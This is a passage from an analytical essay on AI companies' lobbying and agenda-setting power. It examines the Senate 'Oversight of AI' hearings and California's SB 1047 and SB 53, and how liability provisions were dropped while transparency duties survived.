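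Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. But the Chamber had no reason to take a position on a question that never arose, so the study provides little evidence about exclusion at the earliest stages. Air pollution, for example, was a prominent national issue in Smith's data but for years was not an issue at all in Gary. Wilson also doubts some of the statistics. Smith rejected the theory that politicians yield to business in bad economic times because he found no such relationship in his model. Wilson thinks it is risky to base an argument on that null result when the things being studied are so hard to measure. Smith worried that business meets no serious opposition on many technical matters, and that it has shifted public opinion by funding think tanks.

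Researchers disagree about how united business now is. The sociologist Mark Mizruchi argues that the American corporate elite has fragmented since the 1970s, partly because weaker unions left it without a common enemy. Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or is there Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, compares this account with one in which corporate leaders still act together on their major goals. The technology industry fits Mizruchi's account better in at least one respect. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper observed that individual companies, especially the technology giants, were overtaking business associations as political actors, and that governments could play companies off against one another. After the financial crisis, large British banks gave up on a common defence once they understood that the government would impose structural reforms,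 and each fought over the details that affected it.

FAOS's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021), summarizing later research, notes that salience is not an inherent property of an issue. Campaigners can raise it, and companies can try to lower it by moving a question to a technical committee. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (July 2026) described AI regulation as moving into "committees, consultations and comment periods". The public may care a great deal about AI in general while almost nobody follows the definition of a reportable incident, even though that definition may matter most to companies.

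### What AI companies want

The AI industry includes several kinds of business. Frontier developers train the most capable models. Open-model firms publish their models' parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Chipmakers and cloud companies supply the computing power, and investors put money into all of these. Some companies belong to more than one group: Google, for instance, builds frontier models, designs chips and rents out computing. Judging by what each group sells, it has the following to gain or lose:

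| Group | Safety rules | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Pay for tests and may release models later. May gain if rules burden smaller rivals more, or if one national rule replaces many. | The likeliest defendants. Gain most from a liability shield. |
| Open-model firms | Cannot comply with duties to control a model after release. Gain from exemptions. | Lose if courts hold them responsible for other people's changes. Gain if responsibility passes to whoever runs the model. |
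| Chipmakers | Few direct duties. Lose sales if rules slow down training. | Little direct exposure. Lose if customers cut spending. |
| Cloud companies | Lose sales if customers train less. May gain if security rules favour large data centres. | Some exposure as hosts, and more if they also build models. |
| Investors | Lose on start-ups that cannot afford to comply. May gain on large developers that rules protect from competition. | Holdings lose value, but investors can seldom lose more than they put in. |

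Safety rules divide these groups. In May 2024 two partners at Andreessen Horowitz wrote that large companies were trying to control new technologies through regulation (Axios, *Startups and VCs step up their D.C. game*, 2024). At the same time, Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, was asking Congress for policies that would promote open-source AI and force bigger firms to make their products work with others'. Even frontier developers disagree, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over a bill in Illinois. Export controls on chips also divide the industry, since they restrict what Nvidia can sell, while Anthropic has argued for them.

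Liability divides the groups much less. They differ over who should pay, and an open-model firm would prefer responsibility to fall on the companies that use its models, but no group gains much from a general increase in lawsuits. According to Issue One, Meta tried during Senate negotiations over the Kids Online Safety Act to insert language giving the industry complete immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. As in the volunteer's dilemma, other companies would have benefited from that clause whether or not they had helped pay for it. Meta had an unusually strong reason to act because juries in California and New Mexico had already found against it.

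Blocking also helps companies less on liability, because courts can apply existing law. A company that wants a liability shield has to raise the question itself and win a majority, so a block would help its opponents. Having many AI firms therefore gives the industry a smaller advantage on liability than in the simple blocking model.

### What the lobbying totals show

AI companies have become much more active in Washington. Anthropic registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, Axios reported that October. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reported that in the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These figures total about $5.8 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives about $7.5 million for the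 same three companies. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting its spending under a tax-code definition while the other two used the definition in the lobbying law, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

The older technology companies still spend more. Meta led them in the third quarter with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the second quarter, Alphabet, which owns Google, spent $5.3 million and Microsoft spent about $3 million. Issue One puts total federal spending by 11 technology companies and their main associations at $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, up 10 percent from a year earlier. *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives a broader measure, the almost $130 million that Washington lobbying firms received for AI-related work in 2025.

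The same companies are active in Brussels. TechCentral.ie's *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (2026) reports that Amazon and Meta each spend close to €10 million a year, Apple €8 million, Microsoft €7 million and Google €4.5 million. OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic are among the American companies with the most meetings at the European Commission.

These totals don't show how much any company spent on safety rules or liability, or which side it took. Anthropic's lobbying topics for the third quarter of 2026 included AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's topics included copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). POGO's report notes that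 some of the companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation.

Spending is a poor predictor of lobbying results. American Affairs describes a study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues that found almost no relationship between money and policy change across nearly one hundred randomly chosen lobbying issues. Rich groups often had allies with little money and opponents with plenty. The study also found a strong bias towards the status quo, which helps anyone who wants to stop a bill, however much they spend.

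Silence about AI as a whole has clearly failed. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm. Exclusion is more likely to affect particular provisions, and the models and research suggest several predictions about it:

- Where several developers compete, one that expects to gain from a safety rule should often be the first to break the industry's silence. A long silence among rivals would count against this, or would point to a strong link between them.
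- Companies should exclude safety rules mostly at the later stages, by stopping a bill before a vote or removing a clause. A few firms with large stakes should do most of the work. If many firms contribute about equally, free-riding is less important than the volunteer's dilemma implies, or an association has overcome it.
- Developers should disagree more about safety rules than about liability, so a bill that contains both should tend to lose its liability provisions first. The order of the cuts would not prove that companies caused them, because legislators may have their own objections to liability.
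- Companies should do better on liability while few people are watching, and worse after a widely reported injury. If they keep winning once the public is paying attention and opposes them, Culpepper and Smith are wrong about AI.
- A company that wants a liability shield should fail more often than one that wants to stop a safety rule, because the shield needs a majority and the block may need only one gatekeeper.

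## The Senate's AI oversight hearings: who spoke and which assumptions went unchallenged

Companies can influence what a legislature debates without blocking any bills if legislators come to see the problem as the companies describe it. This influence is close to Lukes's third dimension of power, which is hard to observe. Committee hearings make it a little easier to study because the transcripts record how each speaker described the problem, and when.

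Between May 2023 and September 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the roughly 15 hours of recorded testimony. The analysis drew on Lukes's third dimension of power and on the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that general beliefs about technological progress affect how a society governs a new technology.

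### Who testified

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen. But the paper elsewhere counts 21 witnesses, and its appendix lists 21. Sorted by the categories in that appendix, they were:

| Category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or research | 3 |
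| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

The industry's share is therefore 38 percent on the narrowest count and 62 percent on the broadest. The second figure is close to ten of sixteen, but it includes some of the industry's critics. One is Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had founded AI companies and who told the senators that nobody could guarantee the systems were safe. Another is William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at the last hearing, which Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, dates to 17 September 2024. Even the eight witnesses in the first row had different interests. Reality Defender, for example, sells software that detects deepfakes, so a law against deepfakes might bring it customers.

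No witness came from a trade union, and none came to describe an injury from an AI system or to represent people who had suffered one. The consumer group Public Knowledge and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union sent letters, which Blumenthal added to the record of the first hearing, but neither sender could respond to witnesses or take senators' questions.

### Three assumptions

Leach identifies three assumptions that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that his company was building tools that might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". In Leach's view, senators repeated such promises without the qualifications.

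The second assumption is that nobody can stop AI's development. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put it back. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that the AI American companies are building serves the country's values and helps it compete with other countries. Dally wanted to preserve the US lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce Communist Party values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthened democracy and open markets.

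The order of events is a problem for these examples. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript of the first hearing, dates Booker's and Coons's remarks to May 2023. Dally did not testify until September, although Leach labels one of Dally's quotations as coming from the first hearing. Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer in his opening statement, before Altman or any other witness had spoken. The quotations show that senators and executives used the same language, but not that the senators learned it from the executives at the hearings.

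The senators may have heard these three ideas from witnesses before raising them. Blumenthal and Booker both mentioned earlier private conversations with Altman, and Altman said in his opening statement that US leadership was critical, well before Coons raised China. But the senators could also have picked up all three ideas from newspapers or from each other.

Witnesses did challenge some of the assumptions. Marcus said at the start that nobody yet knew whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. When Booker made his remark about the genie, Marcus replied that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as machines that can improve themselves. In *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's volume on the second hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell denies that there is any real trade-off between safety and innovation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive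 of Anthropic, used national competition as an argument for regulation, saying that tighter control of the chip supply chain would give the United States enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on its own companies.

Some of Leach's shorter quotations also read differently in context. Leach quotes Senator Amy Klobuchar on an "American way of putting things in place" just before an executive's case for a market-driven approach. In the transcript, Klobuchar is calling for guardrails and complaining that Congress has left other countries to write the rules.

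The best evidence for Leach's argument is the response to a proposal to pause AI development. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. At the first hearing, Hawley asked all three witnesses about the letter. Altman thought it had framed the question wrongly, and Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. Marcus had signed the letter but said he took it "spiritually, not literally", and preferred to delay the release of products to very large numbers of people. Blumenthal warned that adversaries would move ahead, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Only Hawley pressed the case for a pause, asking whether it would give people time to develop safety standards.

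The belief that nobody will pause AI development can be self-fulfilling, as the belief in US Steel's power could be in Gary. But the people who dismissed a pause included a prominent critic of the industry as well as two senators, and they may have been right about China and Congress. We can't tell from the transcript whether their view was an accurate forecast or an assumption that served the companies.

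Leach also objects that the hearings neglected present harms, such as AI's energy use. Energy did come up at the first hearing, when Marcus said that if every country or state had different rules, companies might have to train a separate model for each, with a "huge climate impact". This made climate impact an argument against a patchwork of laws, which large developers also want to avoid.

Leach coded passages of one to six lines, looking for assumptions that rested on familiar visions of technological progress or on the industry's idea of the public interest. This is a sensible way to find such statements and see how they fit together, but a search for one kind of statement will tend to find it. The paper does not report how often each assumption appeared or was disputed, so readers have to trust that the selected quotations are typical. Counting all the relevant passages by date and speaker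 would be a much better test of whether the assumptions passed from industry to senators.

### Interviews, news reports and an experiment

Experts on AI policy share Leach's concern about framing. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews about regulatory capture with 17 experts from academia, government and civil society. It defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, 13 named direct advocacy, and 10 named influence through academics.

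Agenda-setting has a broad meaning here that includes emphasizing some data over others and framing a problem in a way that favours the industry. An expert who thought companies exaggerated the threat from China could therefore count towards the 15 even if no question had been dropped from the agenda. The interviews are useful for identifying mechanisms to look for, because the experts have watched policy being made. They are weak evidence of effects, as reputations for power generally are. The experts also came from outside the industry, so no one spoke for the companies.

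In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to playing down risks, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared while discussing the subject, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Almost half of the articles contained a narrative that justified the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation. Appeals to the national interest were also common, which fits Leach's third assumption.

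How Birhane and colleagues chose articles strongly affected their results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the Reuters group. From Reuters, they kept only articles whose headlines contained certain words, including "openai", "nvidia", "musk" and "regulat", which favoured stories about companies and their disputes with governments. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. The researchers say they do not measure how much capture occurs. The 249 instances reflect what journalists reported and how the researchers classified it, and many, such as breaches of copyright or privacy law, have little to do with legislative agendas.

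In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff used an experiment to test what causes legislators to engage with messages about AI policy. They worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators, and randomly varied whether a message told a story, gave expert information or mainly described the organization. They then measured how many legislators engaged, for example by clicking a link. Stories and expert information both increased engagement, by similar amounts.

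The messages were assigned at random, so the difference in content must have caused the difference in response. This supports the general idea that how people present AI affects whether legislators pay attention to it, and suggests that technical expertise has no special advantage. But clicking on a link takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill. In addition, the sender was a think tank trying to attract attention, so the experiment cannot show whether a company could use framing to keep a question off the agenda.

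### Licences and the right to sue

Blumenthal raised both safety rules and liability in his opening statement at the first hearing, before any witness had spoken, which suggests that the industry's framing did not control the hearings. He said the law should require AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and that companies should be liable when they cause harm. He also said Congress should not repeat the mistake of Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over content their users post.

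Much of the hearing was about whether developers should need a licence. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, which nobody may produce without a regulator's permission. OpenAI's Altman agreed that an agency should be able to grant licences and take them away. When Senator John Kennedy demanded specific proposals, Altman suggested licences for models above a certain capability level, safety tests that models must pass before release, and independent audits. IBM's Montgomery publicly disagreed with him about licensing. She did not want a new agency and thought that only some AI tools might need a licence.

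Senator Dick Durbin, the chair of the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". US Steel's executives had also agreed with campaigners in Gary that air pollution was terrible, but Altman went much further by naming rules that would apply to OpenAI. He wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, not on start-ups and open-source projects. Marcus warned that the result could still be "regulatory capture", with rules that did little except keep small competitors out.

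The witnesses were receptive to liability but vague about it. Graham asked Altman, "if I'm harmed by it, can I sue you?" Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise, but agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility and did not claim that Section 230 protected OpenAI. Marcus pointed out that generating content differs from reproducing what somebody else has written, but added that nobody knew for sure whether the law covered AI.

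Hawley then proposed a federal private right of action that would let anyone harmed by generative AI go to court. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Altman wondered whether they already could. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits as one tool among several but thought they would be too slow, since a case can take a decade. Montgomery said IBM had long supported basing liability on whether a company had taken reasonable care, and agreed with Blumenthal that a duty of reasonable care would fit Hawley's idea.

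None of the three witnesses opposed liability in principle. This may reflect their real views, but it is hard to argue in a televised hearing that injured people should not be able to sue. Agreeing was also easy because no bill yet defined who could sue, for what harms and with what proof.

Within weeks, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. According to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, it would have removed Section 230's protection from AI companies in cases about generative AI and let people harmed by the technology sue in federal or state court. At the second hearing, in July, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for licences and for liability that would give companies a reason to be careful. Amodei said new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests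 before release.

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a broader framework on 8 September 2023, as Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts:

- a licensing system under an independent oversight body
- legal accountability for harms
- national security and international competition
- transparency
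- protection for consumers and children

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* adds that the framework would have given the oversight body the power to audit companies, made clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI, and created a private right of action. The framework therefore kept the first hearing's main ideas about licensing and liability. It also covered national competition, so the senators evidently did not think competing with China ruled out strict regulation.

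### Why there was no vote

Neither the framework nor the Section 230 bill led to a vote in the Senate. In terms of the stages of exclusion set out earlier, people had voiced the demands, legislators had taken them up, and the liability proposal had become a bill, but the next step failed. This was partly because the framework was an outline, which the Senate cannot vote on. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023.

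The subcommittee also had no power to schedule a vote of the whole Senate. At the July hearing, Hawley complained of "absolutely zero movement" towards bringing meaningful legislation on large technology companies to the floor, and questioned whether the leaders of both parties were willing to act. In May, Durbin had reported that the full Judiciary Committee had just unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online. If the leaders had not moved even those bills by late July, then agreement in committee was not enough to secure a floor vote. But online platforms had reasons to dislike those bills too, so the delay could have come from company pressure, the leaders' caution or a crowded schedule.

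Two committees shared responsibility for privacy and data security, which Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted Congress to settle as part of its response to AI. She told the first hearing that the Commerce and Judiciary Committees would both have to decide how to proceed. Coons said that Congress had failed to pass a data privacy law even though the industry had been asking for one. If so, Congress can fail to act even when companies don't block a law, although companies that ask for one usually want it to be mild.

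The senators also disagreed about the remedy. Graham and Senator Peter Welch wanted a new agency. Hawley expected companies to capture it and preferred lawsuits. Blumenthal supported an agency but warned that without enough money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing system that would cover such a versatile technology, and Kennedy suggested that Congress might rush to regulate something it did not understand. Blumenthal and Hawley combined licences with a right to sue, which gave supporters of either measure something to vote for but also gave opponents of either a reason to object.

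These obstacles would have existed even if no AI company had lobbied, so the lack of a vote is weak evidence that the industry excluded the question. The assumptions that Leach describes are also hard to blame for the lack of a vote. They may well have helped to rule out a pause, but they did not stop senators from proposing licences and lawsuits.

The companies' support for regulation was less firm than it had sounded. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that by May 2025 Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, were urging another Senate committee to take a hands-off approach, and called this a notable shift for some of the industry's leaders. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have supported licensing in 2023 because Congress seemed likely to act and a cooperative company could hope to influence the result. At the end of the first hearing, Blumenthal had described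 the usual pattern of industries saying "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules". A detailed bill with a realistic chance of passing is a better test of what companies will accept, and California's legislature considered one in 2024.

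## California: from a bill with liability to a law on transparency

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which would have let the state sue AI developers for damages after a catastrophe. Both chambers passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

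Liability had been part of Senator Scott Wiener's plans since 2023, when he released an outline called SB 294 to collect comments. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office promised that SB 294 would establish "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable safety risks. A theory of agenda power needs to explain why he had dropped the idea by 2025.

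### Who could sue under SB 1047

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models with similar abilities. That threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train the most advanced models of the time. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or cause $500 million of damage in a cyberattack. A developer that could rule them out had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Any other developer had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and not train it while an unreasonable risk remained.

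Only the state Attorney General could sue under the bill. A court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation, even if nobody was harmed. It could also award damages to "persons aggrieved" and order the developer to delete the model after harm occurred or when a threat was imminent.

SB 1047 therefore never contained a private right of action. Injured people would still have had to sue under ordinary negligence law, which the bill left in place. The first text would have helped them somewhat by having the new agency draft model jury instructions for their cases.

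Wiener had already limited the bill before the main fight over it. He said in an interview that he had rejected strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. He also turned down advocacy groups that wanted to require licences for developers, the AI news site Transformer reported in *Wiener*. He may have expected neither idea to pass, or he may have disliked them, since he called his bill "light-touch".

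### What the amendments removed

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, and opposition grew as it moved through the Assembly. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. Google and Meta also criticized the bill, according to PetaPixel's *Controversial California Senate Bill Aims to Curtail AI's Greatest Dangers* (2024). OpenAI opposed it too, arguing that the federal government should make such rules.

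The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected directly to liability in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm said the bill went well beyond existing law, under which contracts between developers and users often limit what a user can recover. It also complained about the penalty of perjury and the cost to start-ups.

Anthropic, by contrast, told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024 that it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state not to prescribe precautions but to hold developers responsible after an actual catastrophe. Under its proposal, each developer would write and publish its own safety plan. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had misused the model.

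Anthropic was asking for weaker safety rules and clearer liability, which a company that shared a fear of lawsuits with other developers would be unlikely to do. However, the offer would have exposed it to less liability than it might appear. It would have been liable only for catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, and not for ordinary injuries. A developer whose plan matched the industry's best would also have had a good defence, and Anthropic already had a plan of this kind.

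Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the advocacy groups that co-sponsored the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. (In California a sponsor can be an outside group that promotes a bill.) The main ones were:

- The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- The penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division disappeared.
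- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that none would happen.
- The bill no longer named deletion or shutdown of a model as a remedy.

Anthropic had requested all of these changes or similar ones, and Wiener said the amendments took its concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. But he kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and identity checks on large customers of data centres, which it wanted to drop. Others had also asked for some of the changes. Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the perjury clause, and Wiener had promised the Assembly's privacy committee in June to keep working on enforcement. Anthropic plausibly influenced the amendments, but similar ones might have emerged without it.

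The amendments mostly weakened enforcement before any harm, while liability after harm survived and in some ways became stronger. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still let the Attorney General seek damages. Unlike the February text, it also provided for punitive damages and voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. It listed factors for courts to consider in judging reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' plans. The February text had listed much the same factors for jury instructions.

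On 21 August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. It counted the clearer standard of care among the main benefits. Courthouse News reported that Elon Musk also supported the bill. But several Democrats in Congress told the Assembly's speaker that the amended text still had substantial problems (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

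### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August with 48 of its 80 members in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate approved the amended text the next day, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, even when no one was using the system in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He rejected the arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave the matter to Washington.

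Newsom did not mention liability. He wrote that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", which reads more like support for it. His complaint about size also seems unlikely to have been decisive, because the law he signed a year later covers only the largest developers and uses the same computing threshold. Perhaps he minded the threshold less in a law that required less of companies.

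The other explanation is lobbying. The San Francisco Public Press, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, counted 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition to SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that Newsom had "buckled under industry pressure". That may be right, but the fact that the veto followed the lobbying does not prove it. Newsom could have shared the companies' worries about a major state industry without any pressure.

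The companies did not keep liability off the agenda in 2024. Legislators debated it for months and passed a bill that included it, but the governor vetoed the bill.

### How Wiener and the governor built SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of its three leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had lobbied against the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Wiener told KQED that he would introduce a new bill before the group reported and might add its recommendations later. The first version of the new bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), was a short statement of intent to set safeguards for frontier models, possibly incorporating the group's findings.

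The group published its final report in June 2025. The report's motto was "trust but verify", and it recommended that outside auditors check developers' safety practices. MultiState found its principles surprisingly close to those of the bill Newsom had vetoed, but Transformer noted that it lacked any serious discussion of liability. In July, Wiener wrote many of the report's recommendations into SB 53.

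The companies' response was quieter than in 2024. Transformer reported that they now complained mostly in Wiener's office. They said the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a super PAC to resist regulation. Anthropic endorsed the bill and contrasted its disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

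SB 53 lost several provisions in its last weeks. It was one of about 260 bills that went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's "suspense file", where members decide in secret which bills go to the full Assembly. The committee released it with a weakening amendment on 29 August, and a much longer set followed on 5 September. As the San Francisco Public Press and Transformer describe them, the late changes included these:

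- They removed independent audits, which would not have started until 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty for the worst events from $10 million to $1 million.
- Developers no longer had to report the theft of a model unless it led to injury or death.
- Whistleblower protection narrowed to employees in critical safety roles and no longer covered contractors.

One change, however, broadened the law by lowering its threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people killed or injured in the earlier draft to 50.

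Many of the changes helped large developers, but it is unclear who asked for each one. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked with TechNet. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked his staff who had been involved in particular edits and why, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

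The table compares the three main texts.

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or similar performance | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Rule out dangerous abilities before training, or take set precautions | Take reasonable care, and release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
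| Independent audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| What the Attorney General can seek | Penalties, damages, shutdown or deletion | Penalties after harm or imminent risk, damages, injunctions | Penalties |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | 10% of development cost | 10% of computing cost | $1 million |
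| Help for injured people's own lawsuits | Model jury instructions | A list of factors for judging reasonable care | None directly |

For a new model at SB 1047's minimum training cost of $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. Damages under SB 1047 could have been far larger than either penalty. The plans published under SB 53 may still help injured people. Transformer points out that judges and juries could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

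### Did the veto keep liability out of SB 53?

Wiener may have left liability out because he expected another veto from Newsom, which would be a case of anticipated reactions. Or he may have lost an open fight and then, as legislators usually do, looked for a bill that more people would support.

Scott Wiener's two outlines are some evidence for anticipated reactions. In 2023 he promised strong liability, and in 2025 he deferred to a group the governor had chosen. Liability seems never to have appeared in any version of SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press writes that late amendments removed liability remedies, but its examples are fines.

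The sponsor's own account also fits. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener told a committee that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and set up the working group. Wiener said he had put parts of the group's report into SB 53 and then worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration" on further amendments. He was plainly writing a bill that Newsom would sign, but he did not say that this was why it lacked liability provisions.

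Wiener's allies gave other reasons for a transparency law. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, called it "evidence-generating policy" and said that nobody yet knew what AI's harms would be. That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but also a convenient one after the earlier bill's defeat. Calvin, who had moved to Encode, another co-sponsor, described disclosure as a "bare minimum" in TechCrunch's *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. This suggests that he would have accepted a stronger law, but it doesn't show that he asked for liability and Wiener refused.

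The veto message is the main difficulty for the anticipated-reactions account. If Wiener had gone only by Newsom's stated objections, he would have changed which models the bill covered and kept the liability provisions. To conclude from the veto that liability was the problem, he would also have had to consider the companies' complaints or private talks with the governor's office. He probably drew on both, but only the complaints are on record.

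The votes only partly support the idea that SB 53 was simply more popular than SB 1047. It passed the Assembly by 57 to 7, according to the San Francisco Public Press, though FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 members in favour. Either figure exceeds the 54 votes needed to override a veto, a threshold SB 1047 had not reached. But the final Senate vote was 29 to 8, a narrower margin than SB 1047 had in May 2024. SB 1047 already had majorities in both chambers, so Wiener most needed the governor's signature.

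Anticipated reactions probably explain why legislators did not consider liability in SB 53, but the reaction they anticipated was the governor's. Wiener knew what to expect because he had lost openly in 2024, when the governor vetoed his earlier bill, so this case combines the two explanations. In Gary, by contrast, US Steel's reputation was enough to influence the agenda without any action by the company. Whether AI companies had power over the agenda in 2025 depends on whether they caused the 2024 veto, and the evidence that they did is circumstantial. A draft of SB 53 with a liability clause, or a message from the governor's office asking Wiener to leave one out, would greatly strengthen the case that the governor's expected reaction kept liability out of the bill.

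Wiener had put the audits in the bill, as Newsom's own experts had recommended, so self-censorship does not explain their loss. Someone persuaded him or the committee to remove them after the bill had reached its final stages. Companies would be expected to weaken a safety rule this way, by getting a clause removed late and out of public view, but Wiener's staff have stayed silent, so it is impossible to say which company, if any, was responsible.

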